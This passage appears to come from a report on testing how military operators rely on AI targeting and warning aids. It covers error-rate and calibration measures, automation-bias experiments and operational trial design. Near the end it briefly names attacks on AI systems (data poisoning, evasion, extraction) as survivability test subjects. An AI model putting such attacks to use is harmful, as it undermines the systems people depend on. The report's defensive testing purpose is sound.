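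Combining the two error rates into one score can also mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for appropriate reliance but did not make people better at overriding wrong advice. A strike cell that read only the combined score might think the explanations had made it safer.

Guo and colleagues offer the most informative diagnosis when testers have the answers people gave before seeing the AI's and can estimate the losses from wrong decisions. They define reliance as the chance that a person follows the AI when the two disagree. They then measure separately the loss from following it too often or too rarely and the loss from following it in the wrong cases.

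Suppose the images were detailed enough for an ideal analyst to judge all 42 disagreements correctly. She would accept 30 marks. Crew A accepted 25, so by this definition it relied on the aid slightly too little, despite its 60 per cent over-reliance rate. If the analyst had accepted only 25 marks, all of them right, she would have lost just five launchers, a cost of 5. Crew A's cost on these images was 49, so the other 44 came from choosing the wrong marks to accept. An instructor who told the crew to trust the aid less would not be correcting that fault.

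A sensible report of most military tests would include the two error rates with their counts, the cases of initial agreement, and the total cost under the commander's ratio. The more elaborate measures can then help explain a poor result.

### Whether the machine's stated confidence is right

Many systems display a confidence level with each output, which could help an operator apply the threshold. The confidence level is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 90 per cent of the marks showing 90 per cent are correct. A model's raw score may not be calibrated, even if the display shows it as a percentage.

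To check, testers sort the marks into bands by stated confidence and compare each band's average with the share that were right. Here is a hypothetical result for 1,000 marks:

| Stated confidence | Marks | Average stated | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% |
| 90–100% | 500 | 96% | 86% |

The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of marks in each band, is 9 percentage points. Testers should report the gap in each band as well as the average, because a gap matters most near the threshold.

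In this example, an analyst who applied the 91 per cent threshold to the display would accept all 500 marks in the top band. Of these, 70 would be wrong, for a total penalty of 700, whereas rejecting all 500 would have brought a penalty of only 430. Her reliance is badly calibrated even though she used the display exactly as instructed, because it overstated the chance that a mark was right. She could correct for this only if someone told her that 96 per cent really means 86, or if she learned it from the right answers afterwards, which she may never see in war.

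Testers have to repeat the check in each important operating condition, because an aid whose confidence scores are too low in clear air and too high in haze could look well calibrated on average. They also need enough marks in each band, since with 50 marks the observed share can easily be off by ten percentage points.

The accuracy of the aid's confidence scores also depends on how common real targets are. Suppose engineers calibrated the aid on equal numbers of launchers and lorries, so that vehicles it marked as launchers with a score of 96 per cent were launchers 96 per cent of the time. In an area where only one vehicle in 200 is a launcher, marks with the same score would be right only about 11 per cent of the time, even if the vehicles looked exactly as they did in the test. Engineers can often correct the scores by adjusting them to match results on new data, but that data has to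 reflect the mix of vehicles the unit expects, and they have to check the correction on separate data.

Good calibration is not enough to make a display useful. If the aid showed 75 per cent beside all 1,000 marks, it would be perfectly calibrated, since 750 of them were right, but it would not help the analyst decide which to reject.

Testers can check operators in the same way, by asking them how likely each mark is to be right and comparing their answers with the results. Researchers rarely seem to do this. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026) found no formal calibration analysis in the six studies they reviewed for *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*.

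### Why trust questionnaires do not measure reliance

The Department of Defense includes calibrated trust among the subjects that developmental testers should examine. Testers can study trust most easily by handing out a questionnaire at the end of an exercise, but the answers record an attitude to the whole system, while reliance consists of decisions about particular outputs.

Trust and reliance are related, but only moderately. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people with higher scores on a scale of trust and belief followed AI advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often people followed the advice. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether people followed the right advice, because it could occur if crews that trusted the aid accepted everything and crews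 that distrusted it rejected everything.

Changes in trust are also a poor guide to changes in behaviour. Fike and colleagues conclude that when people report less trust, they do not reliably cut back their reliance to match. Their review covers six studies, only one of which deliberately exposed people to AI errors, so it is better evidence that trust and reliance can diverge than of how often they do.

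Questionnaires still help testers find out why a crew behaves as it does. If crew B rejects correct marks because its analysts think the aid is useless in haze, testers will learn this faster by asking a few questions than by studying the error rates. They should treat the answers as a possible explanation of the error rates, never as a substitute for them.

### Whether reliance should fit the task and the team

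In *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, Pfaff (2026) argues that armed forces focus too much on whether the machine is reliable. He thinks they should ask whether people and machines together can understand a changing situation and adapt to it.

He cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop paying attention. Suppose an aid makes 100 wrong marks in 1,000 and analysts catch 75 of them, so 25 get through. Engineers then reduce the wrong marks to 40, but the analysts relax and catch only ten, so 30 get through. More errors now get through even though the aid has improved, which is a good reason to measure the crew as well as the machine. The over-reliance rate would show the problem, because it would rise from 25 to 75 per cent.

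Testers can also take account of the team when they set the threshold for accepting a mark. If a radar operator stops 80 per cent of the wrong marks that an analyst accepts, the expected harm from accepting one falls from 10 to 2, and her threshold falls from 91 to 67 per cent. She is then right to accept some marks she would reject if she worked alone. But the radar operator may check less carefully because he assumes she already has, so testers have to measure the two together before lowering her threshold.

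Pfaff's objection is strongest for systems that propose plans or predict what an enemy will do. He accepts reliability as a reasonable standard for software that identifies vehicles, where someone can in principle check the answer. But the best available plan may fail, or a plan may succeed by luck, so testers cannot sort plans into right and wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis likewise note that researchers have barely explored measures for generative AI, whose output often has no single correct answer.

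Fit is harder to measure. Pfaff suggests that commanders assess how well the whole system presents relevant information, produces plausible explanations and revises them after feedback, but he gives no scale and no trial results. Until someone develops a scale, testers can apply the error rates to the parts of a plan that have right answers, such as whether a bridge will carry a tank or whether a column has enough fuel to reach its objective, and count how often the staff accepted a wrong figure. For the rest of the plan, they could record whether the staff considered an alternative and whether it changed course when a new report contradicted the system's prediction.

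## What experiments show about over-reliance and under-reliance

In experiments, researchers can decide when the machine will be wrong and count how often people make errors by following it, which accident investigators can almost never do. Psychologists ran experiments of this kind on cockpit automation in the 1990s, and more recent ones have tested members of the public, cadets and serving soldiers with advice labelled as coming from AI. Some experiments found mostly over-reliance and others mostly under-reliance, partly because they counted different things.

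### Students with an imperfect cockpit aid

*Does automation bias decision-making* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who did a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft and recommended actions. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes what is almost certainly the same experiment more fully. Eighty students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over eight trials of about eight minutes each, 100 events required a response, such as a gauge moving into its red zone.

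Half the students had the aid, which gave a correct prompt for 88 of the 100 events, no prompt for six and a wrong instruction for the other six. The researchers told these students that the aid could fail but that the gauges and map were always right, so they could have avoided every error by checking the gauges and map.

| Events | Average score with the aid | Average score without it |
|---|---|---|
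| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

(The "about 6" comes from subtracting the unaided group's other scores from its total.)

Students with an automated aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The students with the aid also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

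In the 1999 experiment, the aided group did better over all 100 events. The paper stresses that the unaided group did better, but this was true only of the 12 events on which the aid failed. Users with the aid gave about 11 more correct responses on the ordinary events and about six fewer on those 12. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 mattered more than about 1.8 times as much as a mistake on an ordinary event. In air defence, a mistake on a rare event could easily matter that much more, because the event may involve an airliner.

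The students estimated that the aid was about 82 per cent reliable, both in announcing events and in giving instructions, when the true figure for each was 94 per cent. They still followed it when their instruments contradicted it. A questionnaire about trust would therefore have suggested under-reliance, even though the students relied on the aid too much in practice.

In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the automation did not announce and to follow its wrong instructions. A force that adds a second reviewer to a strike cell should therefore measure how many more errors two reviewers catch than one before counting the second as a safeguard.

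Professional pilots made these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with electronic cockpit displays, and found that making them accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Some pilots also "remembered" seeing cues that had not been there. Because operators may misremember what they looked at, testers who need to know should record it.

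Experience does not reliably prevent over-reliance either. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong advice made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, though the less experienced were more likely to follow it.

### Aids that are nearly always right

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both omission and commission errors mainly to attention. An operator with several jobs pays less attention to the one the machine seems to be handling.

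This would explain a finding in Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues quote. People made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Users are reminded to check an aid when it fails every few minutes, but not when it has been right all week.

Kahn and colleagues infer that higher accuracy makes automation bias more likely. But the comparison was between steady and varying accuracy, so steadiness may matter as much as accuracy.

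The finding is no reason to prefer a less accurate aid, because analysts can catch a larger share of its errors and still miss more of them in total. Suppose a steady aid makes 20 errors in 1,000 marks and analysts accept half of them, while an erratic aid makes 200 and analysts accept a quarter. Ten errors get through with the steady aid and 50 with the erratic one.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

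In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by features such as the shape of the tail. There were 1,000 participants in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. They practised five times with feedback and then did ten test rounds. In each test round, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft with some of its features hidden.

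In most rounds, participants received advice after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers attributed the advice to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and described the adviser's testing and training as either extensive or still under way. They decided at random whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. The researchers also scored each person's background in AI from their familiarity with the subject, experience of using the technology and performance on two quiz questions. The table gives the estimated chance that a person would change their answer after advice from the AI.

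| Measure | Lowest score | At the peak | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined background | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to follow it. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. They conclude that automation bias is most likely at average levels of exposure to AI, and aversion to AI is most likely at the lowest levels.

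The percentages do not quite establish that, because they include changes made after both right and wrong advice. Someone who changes her answer 25 per cent of the time could be correcting her own mistakes. The estimates for the highest scores are also based on few people, since only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly.

Better evidence comes from how often the changed answers were right. Among people who had done badly during practice and then changed an answer on the AI's advice, about half of those with the weakest AI background moved to the right answer, compared with nearly 70 per cent of those with the strongest. If their first answers were no better than guesses, changing them blindly would also have been right about half the time. People who knew more about AI therefore seem to have been better at choosing when to follow it. However, the researchers did not assign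 anyone to learn about AI, so the better-informed may have differed in other ways.

People who did well in practice changed their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got all five practice rounds right changed 18 per cent of their answers, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right. This makes sense because someone who is good at the task has less to gain from advice that is right half the time.

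### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point. They invited 529 cadets from a compulsory course, offering a tiny amount of course credit, and 236 completed the test. They compared these cadets with 702 people from the earlier international survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

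The researchers counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Cadets changed to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers used a statistical model to adjust for differences between the groups, the estimates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

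These pairs of figures differ because they have different denominators. The model used only trials in which the AI's advice was wrong, while the reported totals of 516 and 1,592 appear to cover all AI-advised trials in the easier rounds, including those in which the AI was right and could not mislead anyone. Each participant had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 such trials and 702 civilians about 1,560, which is close to the reported totals.

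The error rates in the table are estimates recalculated from the published counts, assuming that half the advice was wrong. Kahn and colleagues do not report these rates. The last row also assumes that people's first answers were as accurate as in practice, 77 per cent for cadets and 52 per cent for civilians.

| Changes to a wrong answer, as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 20/516 = 3.9% | 143/1,592 = 9.0% |
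| Trials with wrong advice | 20/258 = 8% | 143/796 = 18% |
| Trials with wrong advice and a right first answer | 20/199 = 10% | 143/414 = 35% |

The cadets were misled less than half as often on every version. All three rows still leave out cases in which someone's own wrong answer matched the AI's. A force would need an over-reliance rate that includes those cases.

The figures for algorithm aversion are more doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of trials and civilians in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not make them more willing to accept good advice. But if only half the trials offered correct advice, these figures would mean that cadets rejected it in 229 of 258 trials (89 per cent) and civilians in 718 of 796 (90 per cent).

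Cadets who identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in practice can hardly have disagreed with correct advice that often. More likely, the researchers counted everyone who kept their first answer after correct advice, including those who already agreed with it. A cadet who correctly answered "enemy" and kept that answer after the AI gave the same one would then count as averse to algorithms.

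The counts allow a rough estimate of how often each group rejected useful corrections. If first answers were as accurate as in the practice trials, cadets received correct advice after a wrong first answer in about 59 trials and accepted it in 29. Civilians accepted it in 78 of about 382 such trials. Cadets would then have rejected about half of the useful corrections and civilians about four-fifths. The true gap is probably different because the practice pictures were unobscured and untimed, but the published percentages do not show that the groups were equally averse to the advice.

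The study has other limits:

- Nobody assigned students at random to West Point, so the cadets may have differed from the civilians before they arrived. They were also volunteers, mostly male and all at an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries.
- The civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little because identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowing about technology, but people's familiarity with AI changed a good deal in those years.
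- The test could not detect omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI may explain the cadets' advantage. Their own results give little support to the AI exposure explanation, because a person's AI background did not significantly predict whether wrong advice misled them, and the gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for it. Something else about the cadets may have mattered more, such as practice in making decisions or greater effort on the test. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

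### Serving soldiers and officers

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a much larger sample of 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a replica of a real AI system for recommending targets. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI for Military Support* that the two experiments found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject AI, especially when a strike could cause high collateral damage.

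The experiment is evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to a targeting aid, but it does not disprove the allegation that Israeli officers approved Lavender's targets after 20 seconds each. People taking part in a study know that researchers are watching. They also have no queue of targets and no commander waiting for the next one, and they have not used the system for months. A unit under pressure could still defer to the aid automatically.

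Greater reluctance at high collateral damage may also be good judgement. If a wrong strike could also destroy a crowded building, it might be 50 times as bad as a missed target instead of ten times. A recommendation would then need to be 98 per cent likely to be right before an officer accepted it, up from 91 per cent. An officer who rejects more recommendations in these cases may simply be applying the higher threshold. Her reluctance would be aversion if she demanded more certainty from the AI than from a human analyst with the same record.

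The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory measured behaviour in a setting closer to a cockpit. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), 17 Army aviators, who averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours, managed four simulated tasks at once. They could hand any task to automation, either on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was 70 per cent reliable in two of the four trials and 90 per cent reliable in the other two.

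The aviators used the automation about equally at both reliability levels. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators may have considered both good enough. Each trial lasted about five minutes, so the aviators may not have had time to notice the difference, and with 17 people the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, operators should usually make less use of an aid that is wrong three times as often, and they cannot adjust if they cannot tell that it has become worse.

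Using the automation helped performance. The task score was about one point higher for each additional 10 per cent of the time that the automation was switched on. Using it did not make the work feel easier, perhaps because the aviators kept watching the automation.

Trust questionnaires, given before the experiment and after each trial, did not predict how much the aviators used the automation. The type of task mattered more. The aviators handed over resource management on their own initiative in 59 of 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. Ranes and colleagues measured how long the automation was on, so their results do not show whether the aviators left it on when it was wrong.

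Other military experiments have tested what would make officers trust AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions. The survey used a conjoint experiment, in which people judge descriptions whose features the researcher varies at random to estimate each feature's effect. In related work on battlefield systems, Lushenko varied nine features, including how a force would use the technology and who would oversee it. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that service members' trust depended on technical specifications, perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight.

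A programme can learn from these surveys what officers want to know before they accept a system. The surveys do not show how officers use one, because no respondent had to accept or reject advice. The aviators' results are a reason not to assume that officers' survey answers predict how they will use a system.

### Workload and time pressure

People seem to accept more help when they are busy. The aviators in the Army study reported an average workload of 20.8 when they followed a prompt to switch on the automation, compared with 15.9 when they ignored one. But the higher workload may not have caused them to comply. The prompts appeared when an aviator's performance on a task dropped, so a difficult moment could have both raised the workload and made help more useful.

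In the aircraft experiment, Horowitz and Kahn found that people given AI advice changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds. The increase was about four points when the advice came from a human analyst, so difficulty seems to make people more open to advice in general rather than to AI in particular.

That result is weak evidence about time pressure alone, because the researchers made the rounds harder by changing both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible. Following advice more often is reasonable when a feature needed to identify the aircraft is hidden, but less reasonable when the person could see the answer with three more seconds. If an air-defence crew lacks time, the force can give it earlier warning or fewer tracks to watch, but a crew that cannot see enough needs another sensor.

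### Confidence displays

To judge how far to rely on a system, operators can use a general statement about how well it has performed and a confidence level for each output. Most of the military evidence concerns the general statement.

West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 per cent when told that it was still in testing. The description made almost no difference to the young civilians. In the full international survey, it mattered mainly to people who already had above-average trust in AI. A good test record may therefore do little to persuade the operators who most distrust a system.

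Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign that they match their confidence to the evidence. In the experiment, however, the advice was right or wrong at random regardless of the description, so the adviser described as "extensively tested" was no more accurate than the other. The cadets could not have known this, and in service a well-tested system usually does deserve more reliance. But the result also means that a false claim about testing, such as an exaggeration in a contractor's brochure, could increase their reliance on a poor system even if the display stayed the same.

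Less evidence is available on confidence levels for individual outputs. In *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses*, participants sorted simulated security alerts with an AI tool, and the frequency of high-confidence alerts could significantly affect whether they relied on the tool too much or stayed sceptical. *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues as evidence that people may lack the expertise to use a stated confidence level.

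A programme should therefore test whether people reject more of the low-confidence marks that are wrong, as well as whether the percentages are accurate.

### Explanations

There is better evidence that explaining a system's advice leads users to follow it when it is right than that it leads them to reject it when it is wrong. Many developers hope explanations will do both.

In *Black Box Warfare*, adding explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led the Israeli personnel to evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. This helps a unit that wrongly ignores a good aid. But a feature that makes people accept more recommendations can also make them accept more wrong ones, so testers should measure acceptance of correct and wrong recommendations separately. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations did not help people override wrong advice.

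Smith and colleagues tested how explanations affect trust in a pilot study of medical triage, the sorting of casualties by priority. They recruited 263 civilians without medical training, mostly through Reddit, and asked each to choose which casualty to treat in several scenarios. Participants then rated their trust in a simulated decision-maker that had made the same choice or the opposite one in a similar scenario. Some saw an explanation of its choice, some could open one by pressing a button, and some got none.

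Agreement had the clearest effect on trust. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the simulated decision-maker had made the same choice as the participant. Trust was somewhat lower without an explanation, but chance could plausibly account for the difference (p = 0.10). The paper's results do not support the claim in its abstract that explanations had the greatest effect on people who already agreed with the AI, since none of the tests for such an effect was significant.

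The effect of agreement is still a concern for testers. If people trust a system because it agrees with them, they will be least suspicious when they and the system have made the same mistake. But the triage scenarios had no single right answer, and participants rated their trust without having to act on any advice, so the study cannot show how often this would lead to an error.

The content of an explanation probably matters more than whether there is one. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti to support designs that get people to question an output and verify it independently. They warn that explanations which are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. For the launcher-finding aid, a sentence such as "the shape is consistent with a launcher" gives an analyst nothing to check. A radar image of the same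 vehicle, or a photograph from the day before, could show her that the mark is wrong.

### Answering before the advice appears

Having operators answer before they see the machine's answer keeps them from copying it but may make them reluctant to change their minds, so this practice could reduce over-reliance and increase under-reliance.

Every participant in the two aircraft experiments answered first, so the experiments do not measure how large either effect is. But they show that people often refuse to change an answer they have already given. By the estimates above, even the cadets rejected about half of the corrections that would have helped them. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that someone may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without actively distrusting the AI.

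The students in the cockpit experiment did not have to record an answer first, and they followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, compared with about 18 per cent for the civilians in the aircraft test. These results don't show whether answering first made the difference, because the students were also doing several tasks at once and their aid was right far more often than the aircraft adviser. To isolate the effect, researchers would have to give two groups the same images and advice and have only one group answer first.

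Until someone does this with military operators, a force should choose according to which error is worse. A strike cell worried about false targets has good reason to make analysts answer before seeing the aid's output. The case is weaker for a base that uses the aid to send troops to shelter, because a delay or an analyst who sticks to a wrong first answer could leave them in the open.

### Advice from language models

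The West Point cadets saw a line of text identifying an aircraft as friendly or enemy, with a sentence about how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. Defense One described the cadets as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot", although they could not ask the adviser questions and it could not give reasons.

An officer who doubts a language model's answer can ask it for the source, which may help her find a mistake. But the model may also produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, and she may find that harder to dismiss than a wrong label. Kahn and colleagues point out that AI errors are now often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures.

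The AI in *AI, Take the Wheel* rarely misled people whose first answers were right, but those people were answering questions in teams. A staff officer reading a ten-page intelligence summary has no first answer to compare with it, and a wrong unit location may be one of hundreds of facts she has no time to check. The cockpit experiment may be a better guide to her behaviour than the aircraft test, since its participants also had other work to do and could have found every error by looking at a different part of the screen.

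## Running an operational test with real operators

An operational test of the launcher-finding aid might take two weeks and eight crews of analysts. Testers have to predict what one kind of unit will do with the aid on its own mission, so they copy the unit's people, training, equipment and workload as closely as is practical. Psychologists studying how people in general treat automation can use students and a joystick instead.

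### Crews and their training

A unit that lends people to a test may send its best analysts to make a good impression, or it may send whoever it can spare. Testers can avoid both kinds of bias by drawing names at random from the duty rosters of units that are due to receive the aid. The sample will then include some analysts who arrived last month and some who dislike computers, and the aid has to work for them too.

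Testers usually learn more from ten crews that judge 100 images each than from two crews that judge 500 each, because a crew's decisions tend to be similar. If one of only two crews has an unusually sceptical chief, half the results will reflect that chief's scepticism.

The crews then take the same course that the unit will take, at the same length and from the same kind of instructor. The developer's engineers should stay out of the room during the trial, because they could explain a strange mark to an analyst in ten seconds, and an analyst in the field will have only a handbook and perhaps a telephone. In its AI manual, the Department of Defense tells testers to evaluate the instructions and resources that users receive, and testers cannot do this if an engineer is giving users better ones.

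### Scenarios from the mission

For the strike cell, a scenario could be a twelve-hour shift in which 600 vehicles appear and three of them are launchers. Most of the shift should be dull. At least one scenario should have no launchers, because if every scenario has one, crews will soon learn to expect it and testers will not see how they behave after a quiet week.

Somebody who has not worked on the aid should write the scenarios, using the unit's war plans and the intelligence staff's view of how the enemy hides its launchers. Testers also have to establish what each vehicle is before the trial starts, because they may be tempted to settle doubtful cases in the aid's favour if they wait until afterwards.

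### People alone, the aid alone, and both together

Testers need three results: what analysts achieve with their present tools, what the aid achieves if someone accepts all its marks, and what analysts achieve with the aid. The second takes little effort to get, because testers can score the recorded marks without an analyst. The following hypothetical result is for scenarios containing 100 launchers and uses the same error weights as before. For the strike cell, hitting a lorry is ten times as bad as missing a launcher. For the base that warns its troops, missing a launcher is ten times as bad as a false alarm.

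| | Launchers missed | Lorries reported as launchers | Cost to the strike cell | Cost to the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts alone | 30 | 10 | 130 | 310 |
| Aid alone | 10 | 60 | 610 | 160 |
| Analysts with the aid | 15 | 15 | 165 | 165 |

If testers had compared only the last two rows, the strike cell would have concluded that the combination works well. The first row shows that its analysts did better without the aid, because five more wrongly reported lorries outweigh 15 more launchers found. Analysts at the base have the opposite problem and reject a few too many correct marks. The verdict for the strike cell could change if the aided crews finished in a third of the time, because it could then use the time saved to check each mark with a second sensor.

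The order of the sessions matters as well. Suppose crews score 60 points in their first session and 70 in their second, purely from practice. If every crew works without the aid first, a useless aid will appear to add ten points. Testers can cancel the effect by varying the order and the scenario:

| | First session | Second session |
|---|---|---|
| Crews 1 and 2 | Scenario A, without the aid | Scenario B, with the aid |
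| Crews 3 and 4 | Scenario A, with the aid | Scenario B, without the aid |
| Crews 5 and 6 | Scenario B, without the aid | Scenario A, with the aid |
| Crews 7 and 8 | Scenario B, with the aid | Scenario A, without the aid |

An analyst who works with the aid first may learn from it what a launcher under netting looks like, and so do better when later working without it. Testers can check for this by comparing results from only the first sessions, before anyone has switched to or from the aid.

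Some operators will refuse to use the system. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which at least one fighter pilot switched off his AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. Testers should still count such a session as aided, because the force will have pilots like him. They should also record separately how often crews switched the aid off.

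### Turning the manual's questions into tasks

The manual lists the human-machine matters that testers must evaluate, but it attaches no tasks or pass marks to them. For the launcher-finding aid, testers could use these:

| What testers must evaluate | Task | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Can users predict the system? | Analysts see 40 new images without marks and say which objects the aid will mark | Correct predictions, compared with the best simple guess |
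| Can they interpret its output? | Analysts choose the likeliest cause of ten odd marks, such as haze or a damaged lens | Causes correctly identified |
| Do they notice when it leaves its limits? | Haze slowly thickens beyond the tested range | Minutes until someone reports it, and marks accepted meanwhile |
| Can they recover from a surprise? | The aid begins to mark every lorry | Time to notice, time to return to manual search, and launchers missed |
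| Do the instructions work? | The aid crashes at night, and the crew has only the handbook | Time to restart it, and requests for help |
| How much work can the system handle? | Images arrive faster every half hour | Images per hour when a backlog first forms |

The first task needs a baseline for comparison because the raw score can overstate how much analysts have learned about the aid. If the aid marks an object in 30 of the 40 images, someone who answers "yes" every time will be right 30 times. An analyst who scores 32, or 80 per cent, has therefore learned very little about the aid.

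The haze task needs some runs in which the air stays clear, so that testers can count false reports. Without that count, they can't distinguish an alert crew from one that declares the aid unreliable every ten minutes and therefore always reports the haze promptly.

For the surprise fault, testers should follow the crew to the end of the mission. Some crews may spot the fault within a minute, then take twenty more trying to repair the aid while the launchers drive away. Others may take longer to notice but start searching by eye as soon as they do. The manual's measure is whether users can prevent a bad mission outcome, and the crews that noticed later could do better on it.

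Under one item in the manual's list, testers evaluate "the existence of confidence" between the user and the system. A crew that is confident in a bad aid would satisfy this item, so testers should also check whether the confidence is justified.

### Seeded errors

Suppose 2 per cent of the aid's marks are wrong, and testers want 100 wrong marks to measure the over-reliance rate. They would need 5,000 natural marks, which would take an analyst nearly 42 hours at 30 seconds each.

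Testers can shorten the trial by seeding errors. In 1,000 marks, about 20 will already be wrong. If testers replace 80 of the correct marks with wrong ones, they have the 100 errors they need. The best seeds are the aid's own mistakes from earlier tests, because invented ones may look crude. To test for omission errors, testers delete the aid's mark from an image that contains a launcher.

However, seeding raises the share of wrong marks from one in 50 to one in ten. The experiments on steady and erratic aids suggest that people watch an aid more closely when it fails often. Analysts in a heavily seeded trial will probably catch a larger share of the errors than they would in service, and they may also reject more correct marks out of suspicion. The trial would then understate over-reliance and overstate under-reliance.

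Seeding saves time only because it makes errors more common, so testers cannot get rid of this distortion altogether. They can measure it by giving different groups of analysts different shares of wrong marks. A hypothetical result might be:

| Share of marks that are wrong | Share of wrong marks accepted |
|---|---|
| 20% | 20% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 5% | 40% |

Analysts' acceptance of wrong marks rises by ten percentage points each time the share of wrong marks halves. If that continued down to a 2 per cent share, analysts would accept about 53 per cent of wrong marks. A straight line through the last two rows gives 46 per cent. Both are well above the 30 per cent that testers would have reported from the middle group alone. If 20 of 1,000 marks in service were wrong, nine to eleven false targets would get through, rather than the six expected at 30 per cent.

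The estimate depends on the shape of the curve, which testers do not know, so they should have one group work at the natural rate. Even 1,500 marks, with about 30 errors among them, would show whether the estimate is badly off.

Testers can check whether the seeded errors were too easy by comparing how often analysts caught seeded and natural errors. Suppose analysts caught 60 of the 80 seeded errors but only 10 of the 20 natural ones. Chance would rarely produce so large a gap, so the seeded errors were probably easier to catch. The natural errors are the better guide, but with only 20 of them, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent.

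The aircraft test given to West Point cadets is an extreme case of seeding, because about half the advice was wrong. An aid that is wrong 2 per cent of the time has one twenty-fifth of that error rate. Cadets might follow a larger share of the wrong advice from such an aid than they did in the test, although the difference would be small if they never realised how bad the test's adviser was. Testers could also copy how the study explained the rounds without advice. Kahn and colleagues told participants that their team was unable to reach them, a plausible reason that made participants less likely to wonder about the researchers' purpose.

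Analysts who discover planted errors on their own may stop trusting the testers, and perhaps the aid. It seems fairer to tell all crews beforehand that a trial may include planted errors, without saying how many or when. In a live exercise, a safety officer must have the list of planted errors and be able to stop anyone who is about to act on one. After the trial, testers should tell the analysts the aid's real error rate. Otherwise the analysts will return to their unit believing the aid is wrong five times as often as it really is.

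### Jamming, deception and fatigue

Testers first run the scenarios in ordinary conditions, then add difficulties one at a time and in pairs. Suppose a rested crew with a clear image link finds 90 per cent of launchers. Jamming the link lowers that to 80 per cent, and fatigue alone lowers it to 85 per cent. If the two effects simply added up, a tired crew under jamming would find 75 per cent. A result of 55 per cent would mean that fatigue makes late and broken images much harder for analysts to handle. Testers could discover this only by comparing the combined trial with the separate ones.

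Testers can easily study the effects of fatigue by starting the scenario ten hours into the crew's shift. This also exposes display faults that a rested crew would work around.

The manual requires survivability tests to cover four kinds of attack on the AI itself. In data poisoning, an enemy tampers with the data used to train or test a model. In evasion, the enemy tries to deceive the model while it is in use. Interrogation and extraction draw information out of the system. A specialist team runs these tests in a protected setting. The operational testers want to know how an attack affects the mission and whether anyone notices it.

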